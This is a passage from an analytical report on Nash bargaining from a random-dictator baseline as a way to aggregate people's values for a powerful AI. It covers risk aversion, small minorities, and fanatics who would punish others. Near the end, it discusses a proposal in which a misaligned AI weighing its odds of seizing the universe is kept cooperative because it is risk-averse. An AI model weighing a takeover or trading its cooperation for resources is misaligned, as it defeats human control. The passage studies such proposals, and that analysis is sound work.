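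These experiments leave out most of what a person would care about under someone else's rule. The dictators divide a windfall with one other person, and Larney and colleagues note that people give less of money they have earned. Some dictators give because they want approval, which might matter less to someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation, or might matter more once survival and comfort are assured. A ruler who shared half of all resources but banned your religion would count as very generous in a dictator game. Historical rulers did have power over such things, but most of them fought for it and had to keep their supporters happy, so they are a poor guide to a randomly chosen person with an obedient AI. This evidence also doesn't cover extrapolated people, who might be kinder than we are or might reason their way out of the norms that now make them share.

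Errors in these predictions can favor one party, and they can also leave Nash's formula with no solution. The parties can always achieve their true baselines together by holding the lottery, but they may not be able to achieve the estimated ones. If Ana and Ben each have an even chance of controlling their 100 units, their true baselines are 50 and 50. If someone overestimates how generous each would be to the other and sets both baselines at 55, no division of the 100 units gives both of them that much.

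## What Nash bargaining yields from this baseline

The parties could always draw a name and let the winner rule instead of making a deal, and Nash's formula never leaves anyone below the baseline. If the baselines are accurate, the bargain therefore gives every party at least as much expected utility as this lottery.

This guarantee covers only expected utility. If the parties agree on another lottery, one of them can still end up with an outcome it hates, just as it could under random dictatorship. How much the parties gain beyond the guaranteed minimum depends on what they have to trade.

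### When there is nothing to trade

Suppose there are two options and each of two parties prefers a different one, with a utility of 1 for its favorite and 0 for the other. Any lottery between the options then gives the parties expected utilities that add up to 1. If one party has a weight of $p$, random dictatorship gives it an expected utility of $p$ and the other party $1-p$. Any outcome that is better for one party is worse for the other, who would refuse it. The lottery is the only outcome both accept, so in this case someone actually has to hold the draw, as Greaves found.

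As their Proposition 1, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the worst-case baseline leads to the same odds. If both parties start from zero, the Nash product for a lottery that gives the first party's option a chance of $x$ is $x^{p}(1-x)^{1-p}$. It is largest where

$$\frac{p}{x} = \frac{1-p}{1-x}$$

which means $x = p$. A party with 30% of the weight gets a 30% chance from either baseline. With the random-dictator baseline, the 30% comes from the lottery, and the exponents do nothing because there are no gains to divide. With the worst-case baseline, it comes entirely from the exponents.

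Bargaining can also leave more than two parties with no gain. Suppose groups A, B and C from the earlier example can choose only among their three favorite outcomes and lotteries over them. If you count A's utility 1.62 times, B's once and C's 1.77 times, each favorite has a total weighted utility of about 2.37. Every lottery over the three has the same total, so switching from one lottery to another can't help one group without hurting another. The groups therefore keep the lottery they started with, which gives A a 50% chance of ruling, B 30% and C 20%.

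Sometimes the parties can reach the same utilities without a random draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Suppose each of his moral theories values every dollar to its own cause equally. From the worst-case baseline, Nash bargaining then recommends splitting the money in proportion to his credences, but it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum equally highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this dubious, because people who want to split their donations usually wouldn't be just as happy to toss a coin. Parties who dislike such gambles would prefer a split to the coin toss, so they could gain by bargaining.

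### What a 1% party gets

The no-trade case also shows how the baseline treats very small parties. Under some rules for moral uncertainty, an unlikely theory can determine what to do if the stakes under that theory are high enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but she has read that about $10^{19}$ of them are alive at any time. If she maximizes expected moral value, she spends nearly all her time and money on helping insects, even though she thinks this is almost certainly worthless.

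Nash bargaining doesn't compare the size of one theory's stakes with another's, so large numbers alone can't have this effect. A bad enough baseline can. Suppose theory 1 is likely and favors option $a_1$, while theory 2 is unlikely and favors $a_2$. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, if both theories would rather have $a_2$ than disagreement, Nash bargaining picks $a_2$ outright when

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-u_1(d)} \cdot \frac{u_2(a_2)-u_2(d)}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

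The first fraction compares what theory 1 loses by giving in with what it would lose if the talks then failed. Suppose theory 2 has a credence of 1%, and disagreement is exactly as bad for it as $a_1$. The second fraction is then 1, and theory 1 gives in completely if it would lose more than 99 times as much from the talks failing as from giving in. Ben likewise handed over all 100 units when the alternative to a deal was terrible for him.

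With the random-dictator baseline and only these two options, this can't happen. Theory 1 already has a 99% chance of getting its way, so it would refuse $a_2$, and the condition doesn't apply. A theory with 1% credence gets exactly a 1% chance. If Heiyau's credence in insect suffering were one in a million, she would have a one-in-a-million chance of devoting her life to it.

It is less clear whether this is the right amount of influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't take a position on whether fanaticism is a flaw. When people are choosing an AI's values, giving a small sect a 1% chance means a 1% chance that the sect gets the entire future. That seems like a lot, although the other 99% of people would face the same odds under any rule that gave each person an equal chance and didn't produce a compromise.

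### When a compromise is available

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a case with a good compromise. The three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two parties. From a worst-case baseline of (0, 0), Nash bargaining selects the compromise whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the random-dictator baseline is (0.5, 0.5). Nash bargaining selects the compromise from there too, and each party gains 0.2.

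The two baselines give different results when the first party has a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't solve this version, so the figures in the table are a new calculation. The table separates weights in the lottery from weights in the exponents.

| Baseline | Equal exponents | Exponents of 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: (0, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.583, 0.75) |
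| Random dictator: (0.25, 0.75) | (0.417, 0.821) | (0.333, 0.857) |

The full weighted formula gives the smaller party 0.583 from the worst-case baseline and 0.333 from the random-dictator baseline. Along the edge of the feasible set from the larger party's favorite, at (0, 1), to the compromise, at (0.7, 0.7), the larger party gives up three-sevenths of a unit for each unit the smaller party gains. On a straight edge, Nash bargaining gives each party a fraction of the available range equal to its exponent. If the resulting point lies beyond the end of the edge, as it can when there are only two options, the agreement is the nearest available point, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove in Proposition 3.

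With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the smaller party's utility could rise to 2.333 along the extended line before the larger party's fell to zero. The smaller party gets a quarter of that, or 0.583. With the random-dictator baseline, the larger party refuses anything below 0.75, so the smaller party's utility can't rise above 0.583. The smaller party starts at 0.25 and gains a quarter of the remaining range, which brings it to 0.333.

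The larger party's weight therefore counts twice. Its better odds in the random-dictator lottery let it refuse more offers, and its larger exponent then gives it three-quarters of whatever is left to bargain over. The agreement is itself a lottery between the compromise and the larger party's favorite. The compromise has an 83% chance from the worst-case baseline, but only a 48% chance from the random-dictator baseline.

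### Small parties against a united bloc

Double counting hurts small parties most. Suppose a party with weight $p$ faces a single bloc with all the remaining weight. The bloc's utility is 1 if it rules and 0 if the small party rules. A compromise would give the small party everything it wants and lower the bloc's utility from 1 to $1-c$.

From the worst-case baseline, by the same method, the small party gets the compromise for certain if $c \le p$. From the random-dictator baseline, it starts at $p$ and could rise to at most $p/c$ before the bloc refused. It gets a fraction $p$ of that range, which brings it to

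$$p + p\left(\frac{p}{c} - p\right)$$

This reaches 1 only if

$$c \le \frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}$$

For a small party, the right-hand side is roughly $p^2$. Under the worst-case baseline, a party with 1% of the weight is certain to get the compromise if the bloc loses no more than 1% from it. Under the random-dictator baseline, the bloc's loss has to be no more than about 0.01%. If the bloc loses 1% under this baseline, the small party gets the compromise with a probability of only about 2%.

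This result works against the animal-rights activist in Yudkowsky's example. If activists are 1% of humanity and everyone else wants the same things, Nash bargaining from the random-dictator baseline reliably protects animals only if the others gain almost nothing from harming them. Yudkowsky did expect most people to gain little from it, but their gain would have to be less than about a ten-thousandth of everything at stake for them.

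This result depends heavily on the assumption of a united bloc. If humanity consisted of a hundred equally large groups, each with one strong wish that the others would barely mind, the groups would all be in the same position and could grant each other's wishes. Under the random-dictator baseline, a minority does badly when the rest of the population agrees, but much better when everyone belongs to some minority.

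### Can weight count only once?

One way to avoid double counting is to drop the exponents, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, so that credence affects only the initial shares of resources. They say in a footnote that this difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted product is unimportant for their purposes.

With equal exponents, the result depends on how the parties are counted. In the table, the smaller party gets 0.417 under the random-dictator baseline. Counting the larger party as three identical parties, each with weight 0.25, lowers this to 0.333, although nobody's values have changed. The weighted product avoids this because the exponents of the three identical parties add up to the exponent of the one they replace.

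When the parties are people, each person is a natural unit. But giving everyone one lottery ticket and an equal exponent brings back double counting, because three people who agree have three tickets and three exponents. To count people only once, you would need a baseline that doesn't depend on their numbers, such as the worst case.

A defender of the random-dictator baseline could say that the two counts have different roles, since the ticket determines what a person can expect without a deal and the exponent determines that person's share of the gains from making one. This defense is reasonable if you already think each person is entitled to a chance to rule, but it doesn't help much if the lottery was only meant as a neutral starting point.

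### How much protection comes from the lottery

Nash bargaining from a baseline of zero often provides the guarantee at the start of this section too, so that guarantee is a weaker reason for using a random-dictator baseline than it may seem.

Suppose every party's baseline utility is zero, and no party's favorite outcome gives anyone else negative utility. Let $a_i$ be party $i$'s favorite outcome, $b_i$ the utility it gives party $i$, and $s$ the Nash solution, which gives party $j$ a utility of $s_j$. If every $b_i$ is positive, so is every $s_j$, because a lottery with a positive chance of each $a_i$ would already give every party positive utility.

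Now move a small step from $s$ toward $a_i$. The new point is feasible, because lotteries count as outcomes, so it can't have a larger Nash product than $s$. The product rises whenever its logarithm rises, and the logarithm changes at a rate of

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{u_j(a_i)-s_j}{s_j}$$

This rate can't be positive. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{u_j(a_i)}{s_j} \le 1$$

None of the terms is negative, so party $i$'s own term, $w_i b_i / s_i$, can't exceed 1 either. Therefore

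$$s_i \ge w_i b_i$$

With $n$ equal parties, each gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible outcome. If winners would leave the others with nothing, the random-dictator lottery is worth exactly this much to each party. The proof also covers unequal weights. With the worst-case baseline in the table, the larger party got 0.75, its guaranteed minimum.

Bargaining theorists call this property midpoint domination. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, define it as giving each of $n$ players at least $1/n$ of her ideal payoff. The idea goes back to the economist Joel Sobel's work in 1981. Karos and Rachmilevitch note that the egalitarian solution, which gives all players the same utility gain, can violate this property. If two options are worth (10, 0) and (0, 1), for example, equal utilities would give both players about 0.91, which is only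 9% of the first player's best outcome.

*An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel 2004) makes the connection to random dictatorship explicit. If player $i$ had all the bargaining power, they would get their favorite of the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. The midpoint is the expected result of a lottery that gives each player's favorite an equal chance. De Clippel treats random dictatorship as a natural reference point for players with equal bargaining ability, and thinks its only defect is that it can be inefficient. Soileau's repeated lottery, known in bargaining theory as the discrete Raiffa solution, is meant to remove this defect.

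Midpoint domination is strong enough to replace most of Nash's axioms. According to de Clippel, Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that, among rules that pick a single outcome, only the Nash solution satisfies both midpoint domination and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. De Clippel proves a similar result that replaces the independence condition with disagreement point convexity, which requires that the parties still agree on the same outcome after the baseline moves part of the way toward it in a straight line. So anyone who thinks a fair bargain should never be worse than a fair lottery has a strong reason to use Nash's rule, even if the lottery isn't the baseline.

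### What the lottery adds

Under De Clippel's second condition, changing the baseline from zero to the lottery does not change the agreement if the lottery lies on the straight line between zero and the agreement reached from zero. With equal weights and a compromise at (0.7, 0.7), for example, the agreement stays the same because the lottery's point, (0.5, 0.5), lies on that line.

Otherwise, the lottery can change how the parties share their gains. Suppose they have equal weights and the options are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 1). From a baseline of zero, Nash bargaining picks (0.9, 0.5). The second party gets 0.5, the same as it would expect from the lottery, so only the first party gains from cooperating instead of drawing lots. From the random-dictator baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the agreement is (0.7, 0.611), and both parties gain.

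The lottery can also change what each player is guaranteed if winners would treat others well. De Clippel gives the example of two players who can reach (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and mixtures of these. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 1). The second player's favorite is also (1, 1), so the lottery gives the first player an expected utility of 1.5 and the second 0.5. If the lottery is the disagreement point, the first player would refuse (1, 1), and the lottery would be the outcome. De Clippel's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that players can always transfer utility to one another above the disagreement point, so a dictator would leave the others with only their disagreement utilities.

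The random-dictator baseline also makes the agreement depend on options that the agreement gives no chance. In the example with (0.9, 0.5), suppose the first party's favorite, (1, 0), becomes unavailable. The agreement gave that option no chance, so by Nash's fourth axiom it would not change if the baseline stayed fixed. But (0.9, 0.5) is now the first party's favorite, and the baseline moves to (0.45, 0.75). This point is on the Pareto frontier, so it becomes the agreement, and the first party gets 0.45 instead of 0.7. With a baseline fixed at zero, the agreement would be (0.9, 0.5) with or without (1, 0).

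Some people may accept this, since the old objection to the fourth axiom was that a party's best option should affect its claims. It is harder to accept that the first party loses because its best remaining option gives its opponent more. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, call midpoint domination "uncontroversial", but that judgment applies to a guaranteed minimum. Using the lottery as a baseline also makes the division of all remaining gains depend on it.

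### One bargain or many

The results above depend on which decisions the parties settle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She gives equal credence to a total utilitarian theory and commonsense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favors killing one over letting two die, but gives far more weight to reducing extinction risk. Commonsense morality slightly favors helping the homeless, but gives far more weight to not killing. In each cell, the first number is the utility to the utilitarian theory and the second is the utility to commonsense morality.

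| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, each has two opposed options, so the theories have nothing to trade. The Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice. This gives both theories an expected utility of 0, with a 25% chance that she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which is nearly the worst result under both theories.

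If the decision-maker treats the two issues as one choice, each theory can concede the issue it cares less about. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash bargaining from a worst-case baseline picks this compromise, (9, 9). The random-dictator baseline is (0, 0), the average of the two theories' favorites, (10, −10) and (−10, 10), and it leads to the same compromise.

Double counting returns when credences are unequal. From the worst-case baseline, bargaining is certain to select the compromise once the credence in the utilitarian theory reaches 5%. From the random-dictator baseline, that credence must reach about 20%. At 10%, bargaining from the same baseline selects the compromise with a probability of about 29%, and otherwise selects the option commonsense morality ranks highest.

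Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on how Jenny groups her choices a serious problem. Nobody can bargain over every decision in a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this the main challenge for bargaining approaches. Maximizing expected moral value avoids the problem as long as the theories treat the issues as separable. This was one of two reasons why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected moral value in 2019, although they describe the comparison as an open question in the published version.

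People bargaining over an AI's values seem to be in a better position because they could settle in advance everything the AI will pursue, but they would need the same complete ranking of possible futures that makes the baseline so hard to calculate. An AI that instead worked out a hypothetical bargain each time a new question came up would be in the same position as Jenny with her two coins.

Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their parliament. A theory's number of delegates depends only on the credence it receives, so a parliament that handles each decision separately can't tell when a group should give way on a minor matter now in return for a major one later. It can end up with a series of decisions that is worse by every theory's standards than another series it could have chosen. A single vote on all the decisions removes the problem, but Newberry and Ord say it would be too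 complex to offer much practical guidance. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, for instance when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear.

Separate votes also cause the cycle described earlier, in which different majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A parliament that started with A would vote to exchange it for C, then for B, then for A again. If each exchange involved some loss, everyone would end up worse off than if the parliament had never voted. Newberry and Ord regard this as almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent from one choice to the next.

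Nash bargaining from the random-dictator baseline weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. When the theories choose between A and B alone, they have nothing to trade, and A gets a two-thirds chance. Likewise, B gets two-thirds against C, and C gets two-thirds against A. If all three options are available, and every theory places its middle option at the same point between its worst and its best, the agreement gives each option a one-third chance. Adding C therefore changes A from twice as likely as B to equally likely.

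## How the lottery favors parties that tolerate risk

A party's utility scale reflects its attitude to risk as well as which outcomes it prefers. This matters a great deal when the disagreement point is a lottery whose winner gets everything. A party that dreads ending up with nothing will accept a modest guaranteed share rather than face the lottery, so the others don't have to offer it more.

The certainty equivalent puts a number on this. It is the sure amount that a party values exactly as much as a given lottery.

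### A bold party and a cautious one

Ana and Ben are again dividing 100 units of resources. Ana still values every unit equally, but Ben now values his share at its square root, so 25 units are worth 5 to him and all 100 are worth only 10. The example and its variations below are this report's own calculations.

If Ana and Ben can't agree, a fair coin decides who gets everything. To Ana, the coin flip is worth a sure 50 units. To Ben, it is worth half of 10, and he could get the same utility from a sure 25 units. Any deal therefore has to give Ana at least 50 and Ben at least 25, which leaves 25 units to bargain over. If Ben gets $y$ units, the Nash product is

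$$(50 - y)(\sqrt{y} - 5)$$

It is largest when $3y - 10\sqrt{y} - 50 = 0$, which gives Ben about 36.9 units. Other baselines lead to different agreements.

| If there is no deal | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| A coin flip for everything | 63.1 | 36.9 |
| Each keeps 50 units | 50 | 50 |

Ben's caution leaves him with about 13 units less than an equal split would. But he does slightly better when the baseline is the lottery than when it is nothing, because even a cautious person places some value on a 50% chance of getting everything.

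That advantage disappears in a large population. Suppose half of eight billion people are like Ana, half are like Ben, and all of them care only about their own share. A one-in-eight-billion chance of getting everything is worth exactly an equal share to someone like Ana, but only one eight-billionth of an equal share to someone like Ben. It is as if the people like Ana first took their equal shares and everyone then bargained from nothing over the other half. The people like Ben end up with one-sixth of the resources between them. They would have received one-third if bargaining had started from nothing, and half if it had started from an equal division.

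### A party that likes to gamble

Now suppose the value Ana places on her share is the square of its size, and Ben goes back to valuing every unit equally. Ana would want about 71 units to give up her coin flip and Ben would want 50, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both.

Mixing divisions with lotteries doesn't help either. If Ana gets a fraction $x$ of the resources, and each party's utility for having everything is 1, their utilities add up to $x^2 + (1 - x)$. This is less than 1 whenever both get a share, while the coin flip gives them a total expected utility of 1. The coin flip is therefore on the Pareto frontier, and bargaining ends with the parties actually flipping the coin. In the earlier cases where bargaining led back to the lottery, the parties had no good compromise. Here they could divide the resources in many ways, but Ana prefers the coin flip to any division Ben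 would offer.

Two parties who both like risk reach the same outcome even when disagreement leaves both with nothing. Volij and Winter (2002) point out in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* that Nash's solution then gives each a 50% chance of everything, however much either likes risk.

With equal division as the fallback, Ana and Ben would still choose to gamble, but Ana would have to accept worse odds in exchange, giving Ben a 62.5% chance of winning.

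### Which theorems apply

Economists have studied this effect since around 1980. The best-known result is a 1981 theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler, which *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates. When two parties divide something and both get nothing unless they agree, replacing one with someone more risk-averse gives the other more under Nash's solution. The table's first row shows this effect, since two parties like Ana would have split the units evenly.

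The theorem assumes that the parties are certain to get nothing if they disagree, so it doesn't cover the lottery. The closest result is in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, where Lippman and McCardle (2012) prove that when the disagreement payoff is random, a party's Nash payoff falls as its risk aversion rises. They assume that the parties divide a fixed asset and that neither likes risk, so their result covers the case where Ben is cautious but not the one where Ana gambles.

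Their numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Two litigants are fighting over an asset worth $1 million. The first is far more risk-averse than the second and would get $405,000 on average, before costs, if they never settled. If the second litigant can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the first settles for about $112,000. If the first makes the offers, it gets about $429,000, only $24,000 more than its average without a settlement. Nash bargaining gives a result between these two.

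Risk aversion can also be an advantage. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers bargaining in which the parties may agree on a lottery that could leave one of them worse off than if they had made no deal. The more that party dislikes risk, the better the terms it needs before it will agree. The paper shows exactly when risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference, but only for a disagreement outcome that involves no uncertainty. A random dictatorship is itself a lottery, so this result doesn't apply to it.

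Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, consider risky agreements and risky disagreement together. According to Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, caution can help in that setting too. Li and colleagues separate two effects of a party becoming more cautious:

- It bargains less effectively, which helps its opponent.
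- The amount left to bargain over changes. It grows if the party's fallback is risky, because the party now values that fallback less. It shrinks if the agreement is risky, because the agreement is now worth less too.

When the agreement's outcome is certain, both effects help the opponent, so a party never gains by being more cautious. When the outcome is risky, the result depends on whether the agreement or the fallback is riskier. In one example, Li and colleagues use normally distributed payoffs and parties whose caution doesn't depend on their wealth. If the parties start out equally cautious, making one more cautious is sure to help the other whenever the variance of the more cautious party's fallback is more than a quarter of the variance of the total they are dividing. Their proofs assume that the parties' utility curves have the same general shape, which Ana's and Ben's don't.

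A lottery whose winner decides everything is about as risky as a fallback can be, so these results suggest that caution will usually hurt the cautious party. In the earlier example, with options worth (1, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 1), bargaining from the random-dictator baseline leads to a lottery that gives the second party its favorite 22% of the time and the compromise otherwise. If that party were more cautious, and valued the compromise at 0.6 instead of 0.5, its chance of getting its favorite would fall to about 10%.

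With two parties, neither would accept an agreement that made the other's outright rule more likely than it is under the lottery. This limits the danger that Roth and Rothblum describe, but the danger can return with three parties. Suppose A, B and C each have a one-third chance of ruling, and B gives A's rule a utility of 0, C's rule 0.5 and its own rule 1. The lottery's expected utility for B is then 0.5, so B would accept a gamble between its own rule and A's instead if its chance of ruling were at least 50%. A more cautious B might value C's rule at 0.7. The lottery's expected utility would then be about 0.57, and B would require a chance of about 57%.

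### What the curve measures

Ana and Ben each want more for themselves, so they agree about every choice that involves no risk and differ only in their attitudes to gambles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a moral theory's ranking of riskless outcomes doesn't determine how far apart their utilities are. They work out those distances from the theory's ranking of gambles, and call this arguably the most natural choice. Ben's disadvantage comes from measuring utilities this way.

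Ben's square-root utility could mean that each extra unit benefits him less, as it would someone who already has a house and a garden. It could also mean that he finds every unit equally useful but hates taking chances. Expected utility theory represents both with the same curve.

Volij and Winter separate the two using the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory of choice. In it, a party values amounts in proportion to their size and shows caution by discounting probabilities. A cautious party might value a 50% chance of a prize at only 25% of the prize. When disagreement leaves both parties with nothing and neither likes risk, Volij and Winter find that the degree of caution has no effect on the Nash agreement. When the parties do like risk, the standard result reverses, and a party that becomes fonder of risk ends up worse off.

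Volij and Winter also question the usual explanation for why caution matters when nobody is gambling. Roth attributed this to "strategic risk", meaning each party's uncertainty about whether the talks will succeed. Volij and Winter reply that the model doesn't include the probabilities of success or failure, so they doubt that these can explain the result.

The random-dictator baseline makes risk part of the model. Suppose Ben values every unit equally but treats a 50% chance as worth 25%. Under Yaari's theory, he gets 50 of the 100 units from a baseline of nothing, so his caution reduces his share only when the baseline is the lottery. In that case, his fallback is worth 25 units to him and Ana's is worth 50 to her. They split the remaining 25 equally, so Ben gets 37.5, almost the same as the 36.9 he got with square-root utility.

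This makes the penalty hard to defend when Ben is merely afraid of gambling, because he would be giving up resources to avoid a lottery that need never take place. A defender could say that any baseline is hypothetical and that Ben would accept 25 units in place of the lottery. But that only shows what he would do if he faced the lottery, and nobody has yet given a reason why he should face it.

The case for giving Ben less is stronger if he gets less out of each extra unit. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, contains a utility function that illustrates this. An agent with this function is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it hardly minds risk over everyday sums. But an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to it once it has tens of millions. If such an agent bargained with someone like Ana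 over $100 trillion, it would get about $18 million with the lottery as the baseline, and almost the same with a baseline of nothing. An equal split would give it $50 trillion, but by its own utility function, $18 million is worth 99.999999% as much as the full $100 trillion.

Whether that is fair depends on whether you think people should get resources in proportion to what they can do with them. Measuring a loss by how much the loser minds it seems reasonable, but it favors anyone with an endless use for resources, such as someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with a favorite kind of thing. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes humans as typically risk-averse in resources, and if that is right, most people would be on the losing side of any bargain with such a party.

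The proposal relies on the same mechanism to make AI systems safer. Suppose an AI with unwanted goals thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. A sufficiently cautious AI would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay. The proposal is meant to hold the cautious AI to a small share, but the same discount looks like exploitation when applied to people who are supposed to be settling the future on fair terms.

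Cautious people might stay cautious after more reflection. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that risk-averse preferences like these seem stable under reflection, at least for AI systems. If the same is true of people, the extrapolated people in CEV could be just as cautious as the actual ones.

When disagreement leaves the parties with nothing, the penalty also depends specifically on how a party feels about very bad outcomes. Rausser and Simon show that, for any bargainer, you can construct another who is more averse to every gamble except those that risk a breakdown or a comparably bad result, and who still gets better terms against every opponent. Attitudes to very bad outcomes are central under the lottery baseline, because for most people losing the lottery would be one.

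In real negotiations, people could try to gain from this by pretending to tolerate more risk than they do. But Osborne studied a simple model in which neither bargainer knows everything about the other, and found that someone may instead want to seem more risk-averse than they are. An AI that worked out people's preferences for itself would presumably detect both kinds of bluff.

### One draw or many

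Most of the penalty disappears if the lottery is less of a gamble. You could divide the resources into equal regions and draw a separate winner for each. With two regions, Ben has a 25% chance of getting both, a 50% chance of getting one and a 25% chance of getting neither. If he values his share by its square root, this is worth about 36 units to him, compared with 25 under a single draw. Ana's baseline stays at 50 because she cares only about the average.

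| Regions, each with its own draw | Sure amount Ben values equally | Ben's share in the Nash agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 36.9 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 44.8 | 47.4 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Ten regions are enough to bring Ben's certainty equivalent within one unit of an equal split. The shortfall is roughly 12.5 units divided by the number of regions, so doubling the number of regions roughly halves it.

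With eight billion entrants, ten regions would make hardly any difference. Even if there were as many regions as people, 37% of people would win none, and someone like Ben would value the lottery at only about 60% of an equal share. With ten regions per person, he would value it at about 97%. The regions could be small, since the resources available to a powerful AI might include a great many stars, but someone would have to make sure that the regions were equally valuable and that what happened in one didn't affect the others.

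Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a related defense of randomizing. If many donors who are torn between two charities each toss a coin to decide which one gets their whole budget, the law of large numbers makes the overall result almost the same as if each had split the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think this settles what a single donor should do, because it solves a coordination problem before the underlying moral question is answered. This objection has less force for the baseline, where the averaging takes place within one procedure. But the designer still has to choose the number of draws, and that choice alone moves Ben from 37 units to nearly 50.

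A party that likes risk does better with a single draw than with many. If Ana values her share by its square, a single coin flip for everything is worth half as much to her as her best outcome. A lottery with separate draws for many regions is worth only about a quarter as much. She and Ben would then agree to replace the many draws with a single one for everything, but her chance of winning it would be about 37.5% instead of 50%.

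People who want the whole world to live by one religion or one law have preferences much like a utility that rises with the square of one's share, since half the world might be worth far less than half as much to them as the whole. More draws also don't remove the risk for people who mind what happens in other people's regions. Someone who wants no animal to suffer anywhere might face a 50% chance of seeing that wish denied everywhere under one draw, and under a hundred draws could be almost certain to see it denied in about half of the regions.

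## Parties who would harm others if they won the lottery

Ben got fewer resources because he was cautious and losing the draw would leave him with nothing. Some winners would do worse than that to the losers. A zealot might want unbelievers to suffer, and an AI that obeyed him could make billions of people suffer for as long as he liked. If zealots can win the lottery, everyone else's baseline includes a small chance of that outcome, so everyone else has a reason to offer the zealots concessions in return for not causing it.

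Cederborg, an AI researcher, built *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* around this possibility.

### A few fanatics in the parliament

The thought experiment uses a parliament with a delegate for every person and a single vote on which successor AI to build. Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so that nobody can blame the result on an AI that misunderstood what people wanted. A small number of fanatics regard everybody else as heretics, and think heretics deserve as much suffering as an AI can inflict. The argument then goes as follows:

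1. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment. They believe that chance will settle the vote, so even a few votes seem worth casting.
2. The heretics' delegates believe the same thing, so they see a small chance that the maximum punishment will happen.
3. The fanatics would give up that small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
4. Most heretics would rather face the lesser punishment for certain than run a small risk of the maximum one, so their delegates agree to vote for it.
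5. The lesser punishment wins.

The only limit on the severity of the lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects those minds to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend, for $10^{15}$ subjective years.

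This happens because each party's utilities only measure how outcomes compare with one another. Suppose the maximum punishment is a million times further below a heretic's ideal future than the lesser punishment is. On a scale where the maximum punishment is 0 and the ideal future is 1, the lesser punishment is 0.999999, so the parliament counts it as almost no loss to the heretic.

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, but such a rule wouldn't help here. The fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody were willing to bargain with them, so they aren't using it as a threat to get something else.

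Also, the heretics accept the punishment only because the rules require them to believe in a lottery that never takes place. If they refused the deal and voted for their own ideal, it would win by a huge margin, because the option with the most votes always wins.

In the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg gives a variant in which half the heretics would convert to escape punishment and the other half never would. The fanatics offer to spare the converts if they vote for an outcome in which the AI torments the remaining heretics, within certain limits. The converts agree because only this deal removes the risk that the AI will torment them too. If the fanatics are 1% of the population, the deal passes by 50.5% to 49.5%.

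Nash bargaining treats this variant differently, because nobody can end up worse off than at the disagreement point. The people who won't convert could veto the deal unless they preferred this torment to a 1% chance of something far worse.

In a milder variant, someone wants everyone else punished but will settle for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as a bigger say over what happens to distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the bigger the bonus he can get. Cederborg expects most readers to think that an AI shouldn't reward people for hatred in this way.

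### Yudkowsky's note

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. In the note, which directly follows the passage about the animal-rights activist, he pointed out that a small group that strongly wants to do harm would have the same kind of influence.

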